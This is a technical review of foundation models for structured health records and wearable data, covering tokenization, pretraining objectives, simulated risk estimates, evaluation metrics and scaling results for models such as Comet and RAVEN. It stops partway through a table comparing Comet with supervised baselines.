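# Foundation models for health records and wearable signals: what scaling has and has not delivered for clinical prediction

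## What are these models, and what were they expected to improve?

A foundation model is a neural network trained on broad, unlabelled data and then adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. Since about 2020, researchers have also built foundation models from two kinds of medical data. Record models learn from structured health records, which are lists of dated codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits. Signal models learn from physiological measurements such as heart rhythm, pulse, movement or brain activity. Both are used mainly to make predictions, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days or develop pancreatic cancer within a year. Hospitals already had models for such predictions, but each predicted a single outcome and needed its own set of patients for whom that outcome was known.

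### One patient, two kinds of data

Consider an invented patient, a woman of 61 who wears a smartwatch. Part of her hospital record might look like this:

| Time | Code | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 09:12 | LOINC 4548-4 | Haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar | 8.1% |
| 6 March, 14:30 | ICD-10 E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes | |
| 6 March, 14:41 | RxNorm 6809 | Metformin, a diabetes drug | |
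| 19 November, 22:40 | ICD-10 R07.9 | Chest pain | |
| 19 November, 23:35 | CPT 71275 | CT scan of the blood vessels in the chest | |
| 20 November, 02:10 | ICD-10 I26.99 | Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung | |

The prefixes name standard vocabularies: ICD-10 for diagnoses, LOINC for laboratory tests, RxNorm for drugs and CPT for procedures. A record model typically takes each code as one token, its basic unit of input.

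Her watch produces a different kind of data. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google dataset in which each day is a grid of 1,440 minutes by 26 features. The features come from an optical pulse sensor, an accelerometer, an altimeter, and sensors for skin conductance and temperature. A full day would hold 37,440 values, but none of the 1.6 million days was full. On average, 49% of a day's values were missing, even though the dataset excludes days with more than 80% missing.

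Wearable data goes missing when people take the watch off to charge it, when the device turns a sensor off to save power, and when software deletes readings that are clearly out of range. Values therefore disappear in blocks, often from several sensors at once, and the blocks are not random. If our patient charges her watch overnight, she loses data from the hours that Xu and colleagues found valuable for predicting high blood pressure.

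Hospital records are filled in at irregular intervals. If a patient's record is empty between March and November, she may have been well, missed her appointments or gone to another hospital. In *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) warn that a single site's data can lack critical events because patients also receive care elsewhere. Keeping only patients with plenty of data skews the sample towards sick people, who generate more of it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those with life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

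The last line of the table is also wrong. The CT scan showed no clot, but the radiologist wrote that in a free-text note, and the code for the suspected embolism stayed in the record. This kind of error happens often. UCLA Health, in *Reliance on administrative billing codes to track medical conditions*, describes a study in which researchers compared hernia codes with scans for 28,600 patients. The scans confirmed a hernia in 36%. The researchers suspect that doctors code the problem that prompted the visit and leave the code in place when later tests rule it out. The figure covers only hernias, and codes for other diagnoses may be more accurate.

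Payment also affects diagnosis codes, because many payers pay hospitals more for patients with more severe diagnoses. In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) studied discharges in five US states between 2011 and 2019. As the title indicates, a large part of the apparent rise in very sick patients may have come from how hospitals coded them.

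A health record reflects the behaviour of clinicians and billing staff as well as the patient's condition, and the behaviour can be more informative. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did. For example, a blood test ordered at three in the morning usually means that someone was worried about the patient. A model can legitimately use this timing, but its predictions then depend on the habits of particular hospitals, which may differ elsewhere.

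### Formats and public datasets

Two data formats recur in this field. The OMOP Common Data Model stores visits, diagnoses, drugs and measurements in the same way at every institution, so that one analysis can run at all of them (UCSF, *Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP)*). The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is much simpler, with three required fields compared with some 400 fields in 40 tables for OMOP (MIT Jameel Clinic, *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*). Those three fields hold the patient, the time and the event, much like the table above. By May 2026, when its developers published their paper, 21 institutions in 12 countries had adopted MEDS (Columbia DBMI, *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*). MEDS lets hospitals share the code that trains a model, a more modest aim than sharing the trained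 model, on the assumption that each hospital will train its own.

Three public datasets also come up repeatedly:

- MIMIC comes from a single Boston hospital. Its version 3.1, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) document in *MIMIC-IV*, covers 364,627 emergency and intensive care patients from 2008 to 2022 and files their diagnosis codes under billing information.
- eICU holds 200,859 stays in intensive care and step-down units at 208 US hospitals.
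- EHRSHOT contains long-term patient records from Stanford, which researchers released to test how well models predict from a handful of labelled examples.

### From pretraining to a prediction

The older way to predict readmission is to train a model only on patients whose outcomes are known, each labelled "readmitted" or "not readmitted". A model trained this way serves as a supervised baseline. One common version is the count-based model, whose inputs are the number of times each code, such as one for diabetes or a chest CT, appears in a patient's record. These models usually use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular implementations. Count-based models take little compute to train and often predict well, so they are the natural standard for judging more elaborate models.

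Supervised training can't use records from patients without a label. Fries (2025), in the Stanford lecture *Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, makes this the central argument for pretraining, or training on a task made from the data itself. A record model might repeatedly predict the next code in a patient's history. Given the first five rows of our patient's table, it would assign a probability to the sixth. One of the Stanford models that Fries describes was trained this way on 2.57 million patients. The task needs no separate labels, so every patient's record can be used. A signal model might instead fill in stretches of pulse data that the researchers have hidden.

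After pretraining, the model can condense a patient's history into a list of numbers (768 in Fries's example). Researchers can turn those numbers into a clinical prediction in several ways.

The way to adapt a pretrained model that takes the least computation is a linear probe. The pretrained weights stay fixed, and researchers train only a linear classifier on the model's outputs. To predict high blood pressure from watch data, they would run each labelled person's daily recordings through the signal model and fit a weighted sum of the resulting numbers to predict the label. If the probe works well, the pretrained model's outputs already contained the relevant information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

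Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained weights themselves. A team that wants to predict stroke could continue training the whole record model on patients labelled for stroke. This may capture details that the general model represented poorly, but it takes more computation, and with few labels the model may memorise the examples.

Zero-shot prediction uses no labelled examples of the outcome. A model that predicts the next code can also generate a sequence of future codes, one after another. For our patient, researchers could simulate 100 versions of the next 30 days. If 12 of them contain a hospital admission, the estimated risk is 12%.

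### How to score a prediction

Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital and 10 die within a month. A model that labeled every patient low risk would be 99% accurate but useless, so researchers need better measures than accuracy. Most look first at how well the model ranks patients by risk.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the model ranks all 1,000 patients from highest to lowest risk, and the ten who die are at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Pairing each of the ten with each of the 990 survivors gives 9,900 pairs. The patient at position 10 has nine survivors above her, the next has 18, and the last has 90, which makes 495 pairs in the wrong order. AUROC is therefore 1 − 495/9,900 = 0.95.

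Even with that excellent-sounding result, a doctor who wants to catch all ten deaths must follow up 100 patients, 90 of whom would have survived anyway. AUPRC reflects these false alarms because it summarises precision (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) and recall (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags) over all possible cut-offs. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each patient who has the outcome. Here those values are 1/10, 2/20, 3/30 and so on, so AUPRC is 0.10. Guessing would give 0.01, the frequency of the outcome.

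Because AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is, it is hard to compare between tasks or hospitals. If 100 of the 1,000 patients died and the model separated them from the survivors equally well, AUROC would still be about 0.95, but AUPRC would rise to about 0.55.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that AUPRC is not generally the better score for rare outcomes, although many papers treat it as such. AUROC weighs all ranking mistakes equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the list. Moving the patient at position 10 up one place, past a survivor, raises AUROC by 0.0001 and AUPRC by 0.0011. The same move at position 100 raises both by 0.0001. AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the list suits a clinic that has few places to offer and needs to limit false alarms. It can also favour improvements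 in groups where the outcome is common, at the expense of groups where it is rare.

AUROC and AUPRC do not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the example, one in ten of the top 100 patients dies, so a well-calibrated model would give each of them a risk of about 10% and everybody else a risk near zero. If the model multiplied its risks by four, the top 100 would get about 40% each, and the model would predict 40 deaths where 10 occur. The order of the patients would not change, so AUROC would still be 0.95 and AUPRC still 0.10. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point by dividing every risk by 100.

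Errors of this kind can do harm. Suppose doctors would give a preventive drug to anyone whose risk exceeds 20%, which implies that they accept up to four needless treatments for each useful one. They would treat nobody if they used the calibrated model, but all 100 patients if they used the inflated one, and only ten of those patients stand to benefit. By the doctors' own standard, each needless treatment offsets a quarter of a benefit, so the 90 needless treatments offset 22.5 benefits, more than the ten gained, and the doctors would have done better without the model.

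Real models do this too, if less dramatically. Van Calster and colleagues tested an established ovarian cancer model on 894 women whose data were not used to build it. Its AUROC was 0.91, but the women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. A simple statistical correction can fix much of this kind of error, but it requires patients with known outcomes from the new setting and does not improve the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure of whether the model leads to better decisions; their list does not include AUPRC.

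### Three promises

*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers hoped to gain from these models.

The first promise is that a pretrained model needs fewer labels. Labels are scarce even where data are plentiful. The Google team had watch data from 60,440 people for pretraining, but only 1,250 usable participants in the metabolic study that supplied its labels for high blood pressure and anxiety. A model's label efficiency is the number of labelled patients it needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers measure it by training the pretrained model and a supervised baseline on 100 labelled patients, then on 1,000, and so on. An advantage at 100 may well disappear by 100,000, so a claim that pretraining works is hard to interpret without the number of labels.

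The second is that one model can serve many tasks. A hospital that wants to predict readmission, stroke and leukaemia would otherwise build and maintain three models. To test this, researchers have to try the same pretrained model on a wide range of outcomes, including rare ones. Jeanselme and colleagues used 14 tasks. They complain that earlier evaluations often relied on a single hospital, a few tasks and one score. Two years before, a review of 84 clinical foundation models had warned that the usual tests revealed little about how useful the models would be to hospitals.

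The third promise is use across institutions. A small hospital without the data or computers for pretraining could use a model developed at a large one. Testing this promise requires external evaluation, on patients from an institution whose data the developers did not use in training. The promise is probably the hardest of the three to keep because records depend so much on local habits. Patients at Columbia's medical centre average 118.4 distinct recorded events a year, compared with 28.6 for patients in Stanford's data. Jeanselme and colleagues think the gap reflects differences in recording as well as in the patients. Many developers expected larger models and more data to overcome such differences, and had hoped scale would help with the other two promises too.

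## How does a model turn a medical record into a risk estimate?

Some of the information in a medical record never reaches the model, and larger models and datasets cannot help with what is missing. Developers first choose a fixed vocabulary of tokens and rewrite each patient's history as a sequence of them. They then pretrain the model on these sequences and convert its output into a risk estimate. Choices at each step affect the prediction.

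### From record to tokens

Comet is a record model that the software company Epic and its partners trained on the records of 118 million patients. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe its vocabulary of 7,105 tokens. Rewritten in that vocabulary, our patient's record would look roughly like this:

| In the record | Tokens |
|---|---|
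| Haemoglobin A1c, 8.1% | the test; bin 9 of 10 |
| Type 2 diabetes (E11.9) | E11; 9 |
| Metformin | A10; BA; 02 |
| Eight and a half months without an entry | one "six months" token |
| Chest pain (R07.9) | R07; 9 |
| CT scan of the chest | the procedure |
| Pulmonary embolism (I26.99) | I26; 99 |

The ninth bin is a guess, and the table leaves out the tokens for age, sex, short gaps and the start and end of each visit.

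Comet splits long codes into pieces. In the drug classification it uses, metformin's code is A10BA02 and the codes for all diabetes drugs start with A10, so the model can learn about these drugs as a group. A laboratory result becomes two tokens, one for the test and one for the value. Waxler and colleagues sorted each test's results into ten bins of equal size, and every test uses the same ten bin tokens.

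Binning loses the differences between values in the same bin. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Before Training*, give the example of two potassium results, 5.5 and 7.0 mEq/L. Both are above normal and 7.0 is more dangerous for the heart, but with ten bins they would probably share a token.

Dates lose detail too. Comet rounds long gaps to a multiple of six months, so our patient's eight and a half months become six. Epic's dataset also dates diagnoses only to the day, so Comet would place the suspected embolism at midnight instead of 02:10. If the CT scan had taken place at 01:00, the diagnosis would appear before it in the sequence. Anyone who tests such a model has to make sure that it doesn't receive a diagnosis before it was made.

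Comet can take in at most 8,192 tokens at once. If a patient's record is longer, the model drops the oldest tokens, starting with age and sex.

Other developers have made different choices. Delphi, the model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, has only 1,258 tokens and records each diagnosis once, at the age when the patient first received it. Young people can go many years without a new diagnosis, so Delphi's developers insert "no event" tokens, on average one every five years. RAVEN, a model from New York University, has 42,337 tokens, partly because each bin of each test gets its own token.

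### Which choices improve predictions?

Developers mostly adopted these schemes without comparing them. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on the records of two million patients at a children's hospital in Toronto. They pretrained eight versions of one transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, one for each combination of three yes-or-no choices. They fitted linear probes for 74 outcomes, including abnormal test results, transfusions and death in hospital.

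| Choice | Average gain in AUROC | Outcomes that improved | Change in pretraining computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint token for a test and its result, instead of two | 0.008 | 73 of 74 | −39.5% |
| The patient's age in days attached to each token, instead of separate tokens for time gaps | 0.007 | 71 of 74 | −9.6% |
| Separate events for ordering a test, taking the sample and reporting the result, instead of the result alone | 0.007 | 64 of 74 | +35.6% |

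A gain of 0.008 means that the model ranks eight more pairs of patients correctly out of every 1,000. That is small, but joint tokens and ages also reduce the compute needed for training, so there is little reason not to use them.

Joint tokens help because they combine a test with its value. When the two are separate, "bin 9" means high blood sugar after a glucose test and poor kidney function after a creatinine test, and the model has to learn every such pairing from the data. Guo and colleagues checked this explanation by training models on codes without values, and joint and separate tokens then did equally well. Adding the values raised AUROC by 0.009 for the joint models but did not raise it for the separate ones. Joint tokens also make sequences shorter, which lets the model see more of the patient's history, but the researchers ruled this out as the explanation because giving both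 kinds of model the same number of events made no difference.

The advantage of joint tokens was just as large when Guo and colleagues tested the Toronto models on adults in MIMIC, but the other two gains were too small to distinguish from chance. What the models learned from children's ages in days may apply poorly to adults. The steps from order to result vary between hospitals, and MIMIC doesn't record them.

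Lee and colleagues trained 156 models on MIMIC and used the first 24 hours of a hospital stay to predict the next 24. Joint tokens again performed better, sometimes by a wide margin. The rank correlation between patients' predicted and actual lowest heart rates on the second day rose from 0.45 to 0.69.

More surprisingly, using 20, 30 or 100 bins instead of ten did not reliably improve their predictions for any group of outcomes, even though the models with 100 bins learned the order of the bins and which of them counted as normal. Feeding in the exact number, by a method called xVal, made predictions worse in all eight groups and lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in each group of yes-or-no outcomes. So the detail that binning loses may matter less than the potassium example suggests, or these models may be unable to use it. The models were all small and came from one hospital, and averages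 over thousands of patients can hide errors in the few whose potassium reaches 7.0. Dangerously high potassium was also the one outcome that joint tokens made harder to predict.

A larger vocabulary does not guarantee better predictions. Lee and colleagues converted MIMIC to a format that intensive care clinicians had designed, which cut the vocabulary from 17,752 tokens to 397. Predictions improved for four groups of outcomes and got worse for two. The start of dialysis, for instance, became noticeably harder to predict.

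Both studies are evidence against the design of Comet and of ETHOS, an earlier model from researchers in Boston and Kraków. Both models use separate tokens for tests and values, and additional tokens for time gaps. In Guo's study, time-gap tokens did worse than giving the model only the order of events. But both studies used linear probes, and neither tested simulated futures, which Comet and ETHOS are designed to generate. A simulation needs some way to track time, and Comet dates its simulated events by adding up the time-gap tokens.

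### Four pretraining objectives

The oldest of the four objectives is filling in hidden codes. BEHRT, trained on 1.6 million patients, and Med-BERT, trained on 28 million, both use this objective, which comes from the language model BERT. If the hidden code is our patient's metformin, the model can use the diabetes diagnosis before it and anything that comes after it. This suits a team that has labels and wants a good summary of a whole history to fine-tune. It is a poor fit for forecasting, where no later codes are available. Waxler and colleagues describe a variant in *TransformEHR* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) that comes closer to forecasting, in which the model reconstructs all the codes of a later visit from earlier visits alone.

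CLMBR, ETHOS and Comet instead predict the next event from the events so far. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. If it gave our patient's embolism code a probability of 2%, the error would be 3.9, and at 20% it would fall to 1.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average error over billions of tokens. A model trained this way can write out a possible future one event at a time, as well as summarise the past. But many events in a visit have no real order. Comet's training data lists diagnoses from the same day in random order, so some of the error that training tries to reduce is due to chance.

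Neither objective directly predicts how soon something might happen, which a doctor is likely to ask. MOTOR, trained on 55 million patient records, predicts the time until each of many events. Models of this type estimate a hazard, the rate at which an event occurs among patients who have not yet had it. If the hazard of stroke is a constant 2% a year, the risk of a stroke within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.02*t*), or 9.5% over five years. These models can also learn from patients whose records end early. If a patient moves away after three years without a stroke, a classifier for five-year stroke risk has no label for her, but a time-to-event model can still learn from those three years. This makes the objective well suited to outcomes that take years to appear. According to the overview in *Clin-JEPA*, ICareFM applies the same idea to intensive care, using data from eleven sources.

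RAVEN, the model in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026), predicts the whole next visit at once. It takes a patient's history and the date of the next visit and outputs a separate probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the order of codes within a visit no longer matters. To get a score for heart failure in two years, Gao and colleagues set the date two years ahead and combine the outputs for all the heart failure codes.

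That score describes what a visit in two years' time would record, not the chance of developing heart failure at some point before then. The chance of developing a disease within five years can't be lower than the chance within four, but when Gao and colleagues asked for scores at one, two, three, four and five years, the scores dropped at least once in more than half of cases for every disease. They recommend using the scores to rank patients, and recalibrating the scores before reading them as probabilities.

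### From output to risk

When labelled patients are available, the simplest way to estimate risk is with a linear probe. Guo and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns the probe's weighted sum *s* into a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A sum of −2, for example, gives 12%. The model processes the history only once, and the same history always gives the same risk. However, the method requires a set of labelled patients and a new classifier for every outcome.

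Simulation avoids both, because the estimated risk is the share of simulated futures that contain the event. To produce one future, researchers draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, add it to the record and repeat until the simulated time runs out. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) generate 100 futures per patient with the ETHOS model.

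The model can use the same simulated timelines to estimate the risk of many outcomes, including combinations of events. A simulated patient who dies on day 8 cannot also stay in hospital for ten days, so the estimates account for outcomes that exclude each other.

Renc and colleagues also restart the simulation after each new token to see how it changes the estimated risk. In one patient, the token for a lactate test raised the combined risk of death, intensive care and a long stay from 0.41 to 0.56. The result was high, in the ninth bin, but it brought the risk back down, apparently because the test order alone had led the model to predict a worse result. Agniel and colleagues similarly found that the timing of a test order can predict survival better than the test's result.

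An event in a simulated timeline is only a code. Our patient has a code for a clot she never had, and a model trained on records like hers will simulate such codes too. Even a perfect simulation would therefore estimate the chance that the code appears rather than the chance of a clot.

### Sampling error

Suppose researchers simulate 20 timelines for our patient and three of them contain heart failure. The estimated risk is 3/20, or 15%. With *n* timelines and an estimated risk *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.15 × 0.85/20) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points. This does not include any error in the model itself. Halving the standard error takes four times as many timelines.

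Some timelines also end early because the researchers cap the number of tokens. Comet's developers discard a timeline that stops before the end of the period, unless the event has already happened in it. If four of the 17 timelines without heart failure stopped early, the estimate would become 3/16, or 19%. This rule tends to raise risk estimates, especially for patients whose timelines contain enough events to hit the cap.

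The risk of a rare disease is even harder to estimate. With 60 timelines, every estimate is a multiple of 1/60, so a patient whose true risk is 1% can't get an estimate of 1%. About 55% of such patients (0.99^60) get an estimate of zero because none of their timelines contains the disease. Another 33% get 1/60, or 1.7%, and the remaining 12% get at least 3.3%.

This makes rankings much less accurate, because all the patients with an estimate of zero are tied. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), Solo, McDermott and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and compare a patient at average risk with one at ten times that risk. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, estimates from 100 timelines per patient rank the second patient higher only 9.4% of the time. Nearly all the other cases are ties at zero. AUROC counts a tie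 as half a correct ranking, so this pair would contribute about 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

Comet's results look consistent with this. Waxler and colleagues used 60 timelines to predict six diseases, each of which affected fewer than 1.5% of patients. Comet had a higher AUPRC than the best supervised baseline for all six, but a higher AUROC for only one. AUPRC depends mostly on the patients ranked at highest risk, who have the disease in several timelines. AUROC also depends on the order of the remaining patients, many of whom are tied. Waxler and colleagues suspect that they needed more timelines, and accuracy on these tasks rose as they added them.

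Simulating more timelines may not be enough, though. Gao and colleagues compared RAVEN's single pass with three next-event models that simulated 64 timelines per patient. The simulations did worse on every disease, and raising the number to 256 didn't close the gap. The pancreatic cancer result is weak evidence about the models because the disease is so rare. Only 143 of 283,814 test cases developed it in the two-year test, so about 88% of average-risk patients would score zero even with 256 timelines. The heart failure result is stronger evidence. Heart failure followed in 1.1% of cases, so only about 6% of average-risk patients would score zero with 256 timelines, yet the simulations still did worse. Some of that gap probably comes from the next-event models themselves, which Gao and colleagues built as comparisons for their own model.

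Solo and colleagues developed two methods that use the probabilities the model calculates along each timeline. At every step, the model calculates the probability that the next token is the disease, but ordinary simulation uses that number only to draw the token. Suppose a timeline has three steps, with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 0.5%, and the disease is never drawn. Ordinary simulation scores the timeline as zero. SCOPE adds the probabilities and scores it as 3.5%. REACH blocks the disease from appearing and calculates the chance that it would have appeared at least once, which is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995, or 3.47%.

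REACH and SCOPE both give the same risk as ordinary simulation when averaged over many timelines. Solo and colleagues prove that REACH never has a larger sampling error than ordinary simulation, but it needs some extra simulation for each outcome. SCOPE can use one set of timelines for every outcome, but its scores can exceed 100%, and it can be noisier than ordinary simulation when an outcome is common.

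Solo and colleagues tested both methods on 11 outcomes at two hospitals. The new methods typically needed about a third as many simulated tokens to match the accuracy of 100 ordinary timelines, and less than an eightieth as many for the rarest outcomes. They saved no tokens on intensive care admissions in MIMIC, which are common and usually signalled by earlier events. These savings matter because simulation is slow. When the team set out to reproduce Renc's system, they estimated that predicting one outcome for about 43,000 cases would take more than 1,500 hours on a data-centre graphics chip. More efficient code cut that to about 165 hours.

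Better sampling brings the estimate closer to the risk implied by the model, but that risk may itself be wrong. The confidence bands that Renc and colleagues draw around their estimates reflect only the limited number of timelines, so they don't account for errors in the model.

### The repeated-code problem

Chronic diseases appear in the record again and again. Consider another invented patient, and a "model" that simply predicts that every diagnosis so far will come up at the next visit:

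| Visit | Diagnoses recorded | Diagnoses predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hypertension, diabetes | |
| 2 | hypertension, diabetes | hypertension, diabetes |
| 3 | hypertension, diabetes, **kidney disease** | hypertension, diabetes |
| 4 | hypertension, diabetes, kidney disease | hypertension, diabetes, kidney disease |
| 5 | hypertension, diabetes, kidney disease, **heart failure** | hypertension, diabetes, kidney disease |

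From the second visit on, the record contains 12 diagnoses. The copying rule makes ten predictions and all ten are right, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 83%. The two diagnoses it misses are the new diseases, the only ones in the table that a doctor would not already have known.

A neural network can also learn to copy past diagnoses, because copying is an easy way to lower the training error. It will then score well on a test that mixes old and new diagnoses. One safeguard is to compare the model with plain copying. Waxler and colleagues did this when they used Comet to predict what would happen during a visit, and Comet had better precision and recall than lists of the patient's past events. A stricter safeguard is to test only on patients who don't yet have the disease. Both Waxler's group and Gao's do this when they predict new disease.

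Gao and colleagues also gave repeated diagnoses less weight in RAVEN's training. When a diagnosis that has already appeared *c* times appears again, its weight is 0.5^*c*, down to a set minimum. If we ignore that minimum, the hypertension codes at visits 2 to 5 would have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, while each new disease would keep a weight of 1. The two new diagnoses would then make up 43% of the total weight of the recorded diagnoses, up from 17%.

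To see whether this helped, they measured how often the model's first alarm came at or before the first recorded diagnosis. For heart attacks, a stronger version of the penalty nearly doubled that share. AUPRC over all events, old and new, tended to fall, as expected from a model that copies less. But the benefit was slight on tests restricted to new disease. Average AUROC over seven diseases was 0.780 with the penalty and 0.772 without it at two years, and 0.752 with it and 0.751 without it at five years. Choosing the right test patients seems to matter more than changing the training.

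Doctors may also want to predict repeat diagnoses. When testing asthma predictions, Waxler and colleagues included patients who had already had an asthma attack, since they may well have another. Delphi records each diagnosis only once, which avoids the copying problem but means it cannot represent a second attack with the same code as the first.

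## Do larger record models predict better?

Larger record models usually predict better, as long as their training data grow too. Epic's Comet models, trained on records from 118 million patients, improved on most clinical tasks as they grew from 62 million to 1 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Models trained on data from a single hospital or local health system stopped improving at a much smaller size. Even the largest Comet model did worse than supervised baselines on many outcomes, including every diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol.

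### What a scaling law predicts

Pretraining a large model is expensive, so developers want to know in advance how large it should be. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a common one for language models in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, the average error per token (the −ln *p* described earlier) on data outside the training set. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *A*/*N*^α is the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small, and *B*/*D*^β is the part that comes from having too little data. *A* and *B* set how large these parts are, while α and β set how fast they shrink. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. In health records, it includes loss from unforeseeable accidents and from arbitrary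 details, such as the random order of same-day diagnoses in Comet's data.

Computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, because every token has to pass through the whole network. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more training. Suppose that *E* is 0.8, that α and β are both 0.5, and that the team can afford any of these three runs:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from data | Total loss |
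|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 billion | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 40 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 160 million | 250 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical. The smallest model can't represent enough of what is in the data, the largest gets too little training, and the best choice is in between.

In practice, teams don't know the constants, so they train models of many sizes, using the same amount of computation for each. They plot the loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size. They then repeat this with other amounts of computation to see how the best size grows. If *C* is the computation, the formula implies that the best *N* grows as *C*^*a* and the best *D* as *C*^*b*, where *a* = β/(α + β) and *b* = α/(α + β). The two exponents should add up to one, apart from fitting error.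 If *b* is larger than *a*, most of any extra computation should go into tokens rather than parameters.

This method finds the best size without estimating *E*, *A* or *B*, so it doesn't show how much further the loss could fall. The formula also assumes that every training token is new. With a fixed set of tokens, it predicts smaller and smaller improvements from larger models. But teams with little data train on the same records repeatedly, and a large model may start to memorise them. The loss on new patients then rises, which the formula doesn't account for.

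### A first test on MIMIC

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, applied the method to MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset of emergency and intensive care patients. They trained models of 1 million to almost 1 billion parameters, using a training set of 217,466 patients and 267 million tokens. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to the six models with the lowest loss. The best sizes followed a power law with *a* = 0.58 and *b* = 0.44.

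They also tested whether larger models made better predictions, using 20 simulated futures per patient.

| Parameters | AUROC for 30-day readmission |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.679 |
| 3 million | 0.704 |
| 6 million | 0.716 |
| 9 million | 0.740 |
| 28 million | 0.742 |
| 56 to 256 million (three models) | 0.739 to 0.747 |

Zhang and colleagues put the limit on useful model size at 28 million parameters, though most of the improvement in predicting readmission had come by 9 million. They attribute this limit to a shortage of data. According to their fit, models above 28 million parameters need more than 10 billion training tokens, at least 37 times as many as MIMIC provides. They trained the larger models until the loss on held-out patients began to rise, and all of them ended up with about the same loss as the 9-million-parameter model.

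Up to that point, models with a lower loss also ranked patients better by their risk of readmission and of death in intensive care. That is useful to developers, who can measure the loss without simulating any patients. But the finding covers only one hospital and two outcomes, and the dataset was too small to show what a large model could do.

### Comet's 118 million patients

Epic had far more data. Its Cosmos database combines records from 310 health systems, most of them in the United States, and links the records of patients who used more than one system. Waxler and colleagues selected adults who had at least two in-person visits within two years, which left 118 million patients and 151 billion tokens. They trained on 90% of the patients.

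They first trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four levels of computation. The fitted exponents were *a* = 0.520 and *b* = 0.512, close to the 0.49 and 0.51 that Hoffmann and colleagues had found for language. Model size and training tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. Waxler and colleagues used the fit to choose the settings for three final models:

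| | Comet-S | Comet-M | Comet-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 62 million | 119 million | 1 billion |
| Training tokens | 90 billion | 160 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| Passes over the training data | 0.7 | 1.2 | 12.5 |
| Computation, relative to Comet-S | 1 | 3.5 | 209 |
| AUROC for 30-day readmission | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.770 |

Comet-L's 1.7 trillion training tokens came from about twelve passes through a training set of 136 billion, while Comet-S didn't complete one pass. A model is unlikely to learn as much from twelve passes over the same records as from twelve times as many patients. The table also doesn't separate the effect of Comet-L's size from that of its longer training.

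Waxler and colleagues tested the three models, along with earlier saved versions of the two smaller ones, to see how the loss relates to clinical performance. As the loss fell, scores followed an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off, though different tasks started to improve at different points. The researchers fitted the curves without Comet-L to check whether results from smaller models can predict how well a larger one will do. Scores on most tasks had not yet reached the flat part of the curve, which suggests that a larger model would do better still.

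There were exceptions. For a first heart attack within two years, AUROC was 0.802, 0.804 and 0.801 for the three models, so 209 times the computation made almost no difference to how well they ranked patients by risk. For new asthma, AUPRC rose from 0.030 to 0.083 and then fell to 0.065.

### Comet against supervised baselines

The study covers 78 tasks. Waxler and colleagues trained supervised baselines on up to 5 million labelled patient histories per task, whereas Comet predicted by simulation, without labels. The table compares Comet-L with the best baseline. The examples are AUROC values unless labelled as average error, for which lower is better.

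| What the models predict | Tasks | Comet-L ahead | Example: Comet-L, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
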